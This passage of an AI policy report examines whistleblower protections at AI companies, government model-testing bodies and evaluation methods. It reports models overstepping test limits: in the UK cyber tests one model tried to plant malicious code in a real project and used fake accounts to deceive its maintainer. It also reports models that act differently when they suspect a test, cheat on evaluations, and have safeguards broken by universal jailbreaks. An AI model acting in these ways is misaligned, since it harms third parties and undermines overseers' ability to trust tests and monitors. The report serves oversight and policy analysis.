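| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of EU law in certain fields, including the AI Act |
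| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Channels | State Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues with authority over the problem | US Attorney General, agencies, Congress, supervisors, colleagues with authority over the problem | Internal channels, public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
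| Waiver by contract | Contracts may not prevent protected reports | Not allowed, and no compulsory arbitration agreed in advance | Not allowed |

A hypothetical engineer in California wanted to warn the government after learning in June 2026 that agents in a test could reach the internet.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns about a danger that breaks no law if, for example, she maintains the company's servers and has no responsibility for risk. An earlier draft covered all employees, contractors and unpaid advisers, but the legislature narrowed it to staff who work on risk. S. 1792 would protect employees on any team. It would not protect an outside evaluator's staff who saw the same danger, because they often work under an unpaid partnership and so are neither employees nor contractors of the AI company. Gitau and colleagues want to include anyone who has access to a non-public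 AI system under a written agreement.

The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds for her belief about the danger, but she does not have to be right. Under SB 53, however, she must believe that the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk, and unauthorised internet access might not seem that serious. S. 1792 requires a "substantial and specific" danger, a phrase from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not interpreted that phrase as requiring a catastrophe.

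The federal bill has a different weakness. It covers dangers only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond", a condition that Gitau and colleagues know of in no other federal whistleblower law. The engineer might have to show that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could cite any repair as an appropriate response. OpenAI, for example, made repairs after the outage in July, but its agents escaped again.

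Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 and S. 1792 would protect a report to a supervisor or a federal authority, but not one to a newspaper. SB 53 requires the company to give risk staff an anonymous way to report concerns to its leaders, which may be enough if the leaders are willing to act. Illinois's SB 315 may also protect disclosures to the press because, as METR points out, one of its provisions does not specify who may receive a report. European law protects public disclosure in defined cases, such as when the authorities have not acted in time or the public is in imminent danger.

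S. 1792 bars a company from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing the engineer because of her report. Its list of prohibited acts does not mention immigration status. Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer, so they can lose the right to remain in the country if they are dismissed.

A company that fires a whistleblower will probably give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes. S. 1792 would make them easier for employees to win, because an employee would only need to show that the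 report was a "contributing factor" in the company's decision. California already presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected reports, though the employer can rebut this.

If the engineer wins, the size of the award depends on whether the court counts her equity in back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity, an engineer who was out of work for a year would lose about $279,000 in cash pay. Double back pay on the cash alone would be about $557,000, roughly what she would have earned in cash and equity if she had kept her job. If the court included the equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. The bill does not mention equity, and courts have disagreed about it in similar cases.

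Finally, an employee's contract might appear to forbid her from reporting. S. 1792 would make such a contract unenforceable against her once she had made a protected report, but that is little help if she believes the contract and stays silent. US securities regulators addressed this problem by making it unlawful to impede reports to them, so they can penalise a company for the wording of a contract even if it has silenced nobody. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI.

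European law covers only breaches of law, so it looks narrower than the American proposals. But a company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. METR notes that the Directive protects employees whose contracts are under EU law, which leaves out most staff at American laboratories. They can still report to the AI Office through its online tool, but would have to rely on American law for protection.

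### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass the bill.

The same month, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act with its own whistleblower title. The title would have covered the whole AI industry and protected reports based on a reasonable belief, whether made inside or outside a company. Employees could not have waived these rights, which would not have expired. By contrast, the draft would have displaced state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues still consider S. 1792 the strongest of the proposals.

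Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte and Trahan took much of the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, from this draft. They left out the whistleblower title. The bill would create a confidential channel through which members of the public, including employees, could report incidents, but nothing in it would stop an employer from firing an engineer who used the channel to warn the federal government.

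The bill might also affect protections in California. It would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws it would override. SB 53's whistleblower provisions might survive because they regulate employment. Even then, employees could no longer claim protection for reporting violations of the state's disclosure rules, though section 1102.5 would still protect them if they reported violations of the new federal rules. Reports of dangers that break no law would be most at risk of losing protection, because section 1102.5 does not cover them.

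### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October it defended the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes both sides' accounts.

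The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in which they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. They feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

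Some people quickly described the three fired researchers as whistleblowers. Representative Greg Casar thought OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Before the researchers published their letter, Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, wrote that he had no firm opinion on the firings, but that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one.

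The provisions in the table support his reading. An evaluator such as METR is not a government authority, a supervisor or a colleague, so neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 would cover a report to it. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers, but METR is neither.

If OpenAI had authorised the contact, as Korbak's account suggests, the dispute may be about whether he shared more than OpenAI allowed, rather than about whistleblowing. That would depend mostly on company policy and his contract. Whistleblower law could still matter if any of the three had also raised concerns with managers, because internal reports can qualify for protection. A court would then have to decide whether the reports met the law's conditions and contributed to the dismissals. Neither side has published enough to answer that.

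The case reveals a problem for other employees. Companies increasingly invite outside evaluators in. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access, which critics thought was too little. A good evaluator has to ask staff awkward questions, and staff who risk their jobs by answering too fully will probably say less. A written agreement on what staff may share would help. Legislators could also add evaluators to the list of protected recipients, if the evaluators had a legal duty to keep secrets. California may be able to do this more easily than most states, because a law it passed in September 2026 sets up a system for certifying independent evaluators.

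### Evidence from other industries

There is good evidence that whistleblowers expose wrongdoing, but weaker evidence that legal protection persuades more of them to come forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the securities regulator did. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

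The economists attribute much of this difference to money. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, and people who expose fraud against it can receive a share of what it recovers. This was not an experiment, and health care differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large. Whistleblower tips also accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm represents whistleblowers, and its figure does not show how much the government would have recovered without rewards or protections. The most encouraging evidence therefore concerns rewards, which S. 1792 would not directly offer, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

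Retaliation was common in the same fraud cases. In 82% of those with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. The figure includes only people who went public, and companies may treat other critics better.

Bans on retaliation have often disappointed the people who relied on them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, and protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial investigation and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing, though some no doubt had weak cases. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and another senator that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the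 first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

AI legislators could repeat this mistake by leaving out evaluators' staff, or engineers who don't have "risk" in their job description. A broad definition is easy to write at the start, but a narrow one can take years to correct, and the employees of those subsidiaries waited eight.

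### Leaks, trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to worry about a badly drafted law. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a competitor could obtain model weights or research secrets by hiring a company's employee. LawAI adds that a company has less reason to invest in research if its competitors soon learn the results. Public disclosures could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous ability.

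Most of these objections apply to public disclosures. LawAI would address them by protecting reports to a designated government office that can handle the reports securely. Such an office would need better security than many agencies have, since a spy could learn from the reports where to look. Limiting protection to that office would reduce leaks, but employees would have no other protected way to report their concerns if officials ignored them. Gitau and colleagues would therefore also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, except where the information is classified. They concede that this would be unprecedented in the United States. A narrower alternative would be to let employees take ignored reports to a second authority, such as a congressional committee.

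The trade secret immunity applies only to reports of suspected lawbreaking. An engineer who reveals a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law could therefore be safe from dismissal but still be sued. A new whistleblower law should protect against both.

Employers may also fear that someone who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety complaint and then call the dismissal retaliation. The requirement of a reasonable belief excludes invented complaints, and a company can defend itself with earlier records of the employee's poor performance. A presumption of retaliation would still make some justified dismissals slower and more expensive. That seems acceptable at companies with few other outside checks, though the burden would be greater for small firms.

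### Why this measure divides the two views least

Whistleblower protection doesn't require anyone to decide who may build AI or how widely it should spread, and it costs a company that never retaliates little beyond notices and an internal reporting channel. Someone with the product view can regard it as ordinary employment law, of the kind that already covers railways and food factories. Senator Coons, for example, supports S. 1792 because technology companies know so much more about their products' harms than regulators do (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Someone with the agent view values the same protection because a single engineer could reveal that a company had secretly begun to automate its research.

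Support is unusually broad in practice too. LawAI found that some prominent opponents of California's vetoed 2024 bill approved of SB 53. It also found that whistleblower protection appeals to both libertarian advocates of private governance and European regulators. More than thirty senators from both parties belong to a whistleblower protection caucus, according to OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers*.

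The two sides could still disagree about which dangers to cover. The threshold in California's SB 53, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, suits people who mainly fear catastrophe, but it excludes warnings that a chatbot harms children unless the company has also broken a law. The "substantial and specific danger" standard in S. 1792 could cover both a harmful chatbot and an agent that escapes its test environment, so it fits the shared case for whistleblowing better than SB 53 does.

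## Government capacity to test AI models

A government can do little with a whistleblower's warning that it cannot check. If an engineer reports that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks, officials need skilled staff and computers to test the claim. Britain began to build this capacity in 2023, when it founded what is now the AI Security Institute. The United States soon followed with a body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act.

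### How a government test works

Evaluators need access to a model to test it. They can download an open-weight model without asking, but they can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees or the law compels it. What they can learn also depends on which version they receive. With only the public product, they may be unable to tell whether a model lacks the information needed to make a nerve agent or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Testing a version without safeguards would let them find out. The AI Security Institute says that it tests leading models before release and that its work with companies gives it "privileged access" to how those companies develop their models.

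The evaluators then design tasks to test for a danger. For example, they cannot let a model attack a real bank, so they build a simulated network, hide a piece of data in it and tell the model to retrieve the data, an exercise called capture the flag. A model may fail because it lacks a tool rather than the ability, so good evaluators provide software tools and plenty of time. They also often switch off the filters that would block such work in the public product.

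Models don't behave the same way every time, so evaluators repeat each task. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 35% for 43 runs and 71% for 122. Evaluators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, urges evaluators in its guidance to choose an explicit statistical model for analysing their results.

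Some results go to the developer in confidence and some to ministers, while the public usually gets a summary. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes trends across more than 30 systems. The institute was blunter in a November 2026 letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the day after he received it.

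The developer largely decides what happens next. It can strengthen its safeguards, delay the release, or disagree with the evaluators and release the model anyway. Neither the British nor the American body can overrule it.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability test measures the most a model can do. For example, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI ran such a test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and combined the results from several fields into one measure. On that measure, it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but it trailed the leading American models by about eight months. Officials can use such a figure to help decide how urgently to prepare for abilities that anyone will soon be able to download. The figure has little effect on the model itself,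 since DeepSeek cannot recall the copies people already have.

A test of safeguards measures how much effort it takes to get round a model's protections. The UK institute's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A delay of several hours will deter a curious teenager, but a criminal group could easily put in that much expert work.

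Behavioural tests check what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm, such as whether it stays within its instructions or cheats when a task is too hard. A very capable model with weak safeguards may behave well until someone misuses it, and a model with excellent safeguards against misuse may still exceed its instructions. A regulator with the product view will learn most from testing safeguards, because it can tell companies to improve them. Someone with the agent view cares more about behaviour, which is also the hardest to test.

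### The British, American and European bodies

The UK figures in the table come from the institute's own page, and the powers of the AI Office come from the AI Act.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Research organisation inside a government department | Part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Part of the European Commission |
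| Legal basis | Government decision, with no statute of its own | Government decision and agreements with companies | AI Act |
| Size | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
| Access | Models before release, by agreement | Models before release, by agreement, with testing in classified environments | Models on the EU market, by legal demand if necessary |
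| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Not lawfully, once the Office makes a formal demand |

The British institute has the most resources for research. Besides its budget, it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power and over £15 million to give to outside researchers. It recruited its leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The government's AI minister told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute their recent main models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

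CAISI is smaller but closer to the companies and to American intelligence. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that similar 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), the tests take place in classified environments. Government testers can therefore use secret knowledge of weapons or of foreign hackers' methods, which a company could not easily obtain.

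The AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026. Two months earlier, the Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and it confirmed an agreement the day before President Trump signed his own order on testing, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

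### The American response to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this worried federal officials and led the White House to support some safety measures after long resisting them. On 2 June the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which still rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines.

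*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, describes how the review works. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can volunteer a model to find out whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose the partners together.

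The 30-day period was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period ends when the partners receive the model, so the government may learn more from their experience before the public release.

A model counts as "covered" based only on its skill at cyber operations. Being able to help with biological weapons or often deceiving its developer would not qualify it, although CAISI could still test for such problems under its own agreements. The order therefore addresses the cyber danger that Mythos had made obvious and leaves most of the agent view's concerns to other arrangements.

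Outsiders know little about how the scheme works in practice. The White House met its 1 August deadline for the detailed framework but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The National Security Agency has a leading role, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

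Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking skill could help hackers, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. But these risks hardly justify hiding the testing procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans should not have to accept high-stakes AI "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". This argument applies to a secret government test as much as to a company's assurances.

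### The UK cyber tests of July 2026

The British institute's best-documented evaluation went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested the hacking skills of several models in 122 runs. Its staff deliberately gave the models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

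In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among 43 with Mythos 5, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. The model was also working on an unusual task without its normal protections, so there is no reason to expect customers to see similar behavior.

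The AI Security Institute published an incident report on 4 August, about a week after the tests ended. It stopped giving models internet access by default. According to its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it has since improved the security of its test environments and its monitoring of what models do in them.

The institute's researchers then recreated the evaluation in a simulation to find out why the model acted as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less strongly. The capability test thus produced important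 evidence about behaviour, which the institute would have missed if it had recorded only whether the model found the hidden data.

### What testers cannot see

A month is a short time to look for rare behaviour. If each run of a long task takes a day and evaluators can manage ten at once, they can complete 300 runs in the 30 days that the American order allows. That is enough to be fairly sure of catching something that happens in 1% of runs. They would need about 3,000 runs to be equally sure of catching something that happens once in a thousand, and a model with millions of users might do such a thing many times a day. The developer may also change the model after the test or connect it to new tools. eWeek points out that a law on testing would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or the complete agent, with its tools, passwords and permission to act.

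The evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It lists the lack of a legal power to demand access among ten gaps in British policy. An institute that embarrasses a company too often may get the next model late. Companies have reasons to keep cooperating, such as free expert testing and protection from the charge that they hid a danger, but those reasons are weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects a bad result.

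Tests before release, however good, don't cover a model that the company never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The MPs identify internal use, training and containment as another gap, and the EU's powers don't clearly fill it either. For people with the agent view, this is probably the most serious limit. Burnham told MPs that recursive self-improvement appeared to have come much closer. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the committee's chair, the prime minister quotes the institute's warning that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development.

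### Models that suspect a test

AI evaluators increasingly face the problem that models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 usually considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation.

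Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

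Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluations, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of cases. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real use, it will misbehave there in 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6% of cases. The evaluation would understate the problem by a factor of about five. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicions would not bias the result, which is why cheema wants Anthropic to measure the difference between the two rates.

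Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes everyone around it is simulated may do things it would never do to real people. This excuse is less convincing for the July tests, where the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for systems that will do real work, because a model that wrongly decides the world is a simulation is dangerous whatever its intentions.

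Some models also cheat on tests, for example by looking for the answer instead of solving the problem, so their scores don't measure their capability. The AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests and treats the amount detected as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some cases. One evaluation was impossible to solve because of a mistake in the set-up, and the model tried so hard to cheat that it set off a security alert.

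Evaluators can make tests more realistic, study a model's internal states, and compare test results with records of real use. Comparison with real use may be the most reliable method, but only the developer holds the records.

### Private auditors and the people who pay them

Private evaluators could do some of this work and could stay inside a company all year. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Marius Hobbhahn (2026) of Apollo Research, a private evaluator, propose that independent staff work within the developer and test specific safety claims, including claims about the systems that watch AI agents inside companies. The staff would check, for example, whether monitors cover every internal use of the company's models and whether they would detect an agent running without permission. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Burnham has also suggested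 that independent experts might work inside the laboratories.

This would address the weakness of testing before release, because embedded evaluators could see models the public never will. They would still need the company's permission to publish their findings. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

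Private evaluators make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a set-up error had connected the models to the internet when they were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's first search of its records found three cases. The company found the fourth after gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside review helped it correct its own account.

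Private auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients can replace them. Credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of securities, gave top grades to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

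AI laws could copy this arrangement fairly easily. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws, and a similar levy could pay auditors assigned by the state. It would work less well at first than it did in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can check a claim about an AI model's intentions, whereas anyone with the right equipment can check a smoke reading. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors, and many of these auditors have worked for AI developers or hope to.

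Licensing is one way to build such a pool. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2019 that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators, which would compete for developers' business. Licensing lets a government require independence and expertise, inspect auditors' work, and close down auditors that are too lenient. California's new certification system for independent evaluators is a step in this direction. But auditors that compete for clients are still paid by the developers they audit. A government also needs its own technical staff to spot bad auditors, so private auditors add to government capacity more than they replace it.

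### Standards tester or gatekeeper

Government scientists would do the same testing in a product regime as in an agent regime. Suppose their laboratory finds that a new model completes a simulated attack on a water company in 30 runs out of 100. In a product regime, the laboratory would publish the method, warn water companies, and help the developer improve its safeguards. In an agent regime, an official would forbid the model's release until its success rate fell below a legal limit.

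CAISI already does much of the work that the product regime requires. According to NIST, it has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, evaluate AI before purchase. An official who declines to buy a model because of its test results is doing what any customer can do, and the developer can still sell the model to everyone else.

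A laboratory is part of a gatekeeping system if developers legally need a satisfactory result from it, or an official's permission based on one, before they may release a model or continue training it. The American order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as Taft quotes it. A government could have the power to demand access to every model and still have no right to stop any. Establishing a laboratory by statute doesn't necessarily make it a gatekeeper either. An earlier British plan to put the institute into law was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Developers don't need approval from the EU's AI Office to release a model, but the office can order them to withdraw one afterwards.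 That power is useful against a flawed product but comes too late for open weights, which people can go on copying. British and American testers jointly examined the cyber skills of one such model, Kimi K3, after its release on 16 July 2026, when its Chinese developer planned to publish the weights within 11 days, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

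Some legislators now want a power to block releases, which would change how companies treat the laboratory. A developer may willingly show its worst results to scientists who will help fix them, but will involve its lawyers if the same results could cost it a year's revenue. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the British institute should not become a regulator because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. The MPs want a regime with legal powers but would leave decisions about acceptable risk to ministers who answer to Parliament. That resembles the split between NASA and the FAA in aviation, but it would encourage less candour because everyone would know whose model had failed.

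A gatekeeper also needs more precise measurements than an adviser. If the law had forbidden any model that took unsanctioned actions in more than 20% of runs, the July tests could not have shown whether Mythos 5 was over the limit, because the plausible range was 11% to 35%. The institute would have needed about 1,500 runs to narrow that range to two percentage points either way. The rougher figure is precise enough for water companies deciding whether to update their defences, but probably not for a court reviewing a ban.

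## Measurements that could tell the two views apart

Government testers mostly measure how dangerous a particular model is. Other measurements could help show which view of AI is closer to the truth. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the two teams wrote that they were already working together on such metrics.

### Where the predictions differ

The two views differ most sharply on what happens when AI does AI research. Both teams expect modest gains while AI automates only parts of the work, because the parts that people still do limit the overall speed. By Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating half of research only roughly doubles its speed. Automating 90% makes it about 9 times as fast,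 and automating 99% about 50 times.

Most of the gain therefore comes at the end. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI companies to reach that point, probably within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits such as the shortage of real-world data to hold them back.

All five signatories accept that there is a gap between test scores and real work, but the teams also disagree about its size. Kokotajlo's team thinks it is small enough that some benchmarks of research and programming tasks can show how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is so large that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

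Both teams expect industries to hand over tasks to AI gradually until strong AGI exists. After that, Kokotajlo's team expects adoption to stop being gradual, because such an AI could switch to new tasks better than a person can. Both teams predicted slow adoption in 2026, so observing it is weak evidence for either view.

### Construct validity and saturated benchmarks

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A driving theory exam has good construct validity as a test of whether someone knows the rules, but poor validity as a test of whether they can drive.

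SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has a similar problem. The model receives a description of a real software fault and writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed the tests. At that rate, a model that scores 80% writes acceptable fixes for about 40% of the faults. METR adds that better prompting or human feedback might improve the result, so the gap doesn't show a fixed limit on what the agents can do.

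A benchmark is saturated when AI systems match or beat expert humans on it. It then no longer separates the best models from one another, and it may never have covered the hardest parts of the job. Saturation is therefore compatible with both views. Someone with the agent view can point out that AI has mastered another difficult skill, and someone with the product view can answer that the benchmark didn't test whether AI can decide what to build or notice that a request was a mistake.

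METR has tried to close the gap with harder tasks. It rates a task by how long people take to do it, and has found that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own summary, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

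### The joint forecasts after a year

The joint essay of November 2025 contained several forecasts that people can already compare with events.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may saturate every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | On course |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Overtaken |
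| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Stands so far |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Stands so far |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Too early to judge |

The first forecast's benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with tools.

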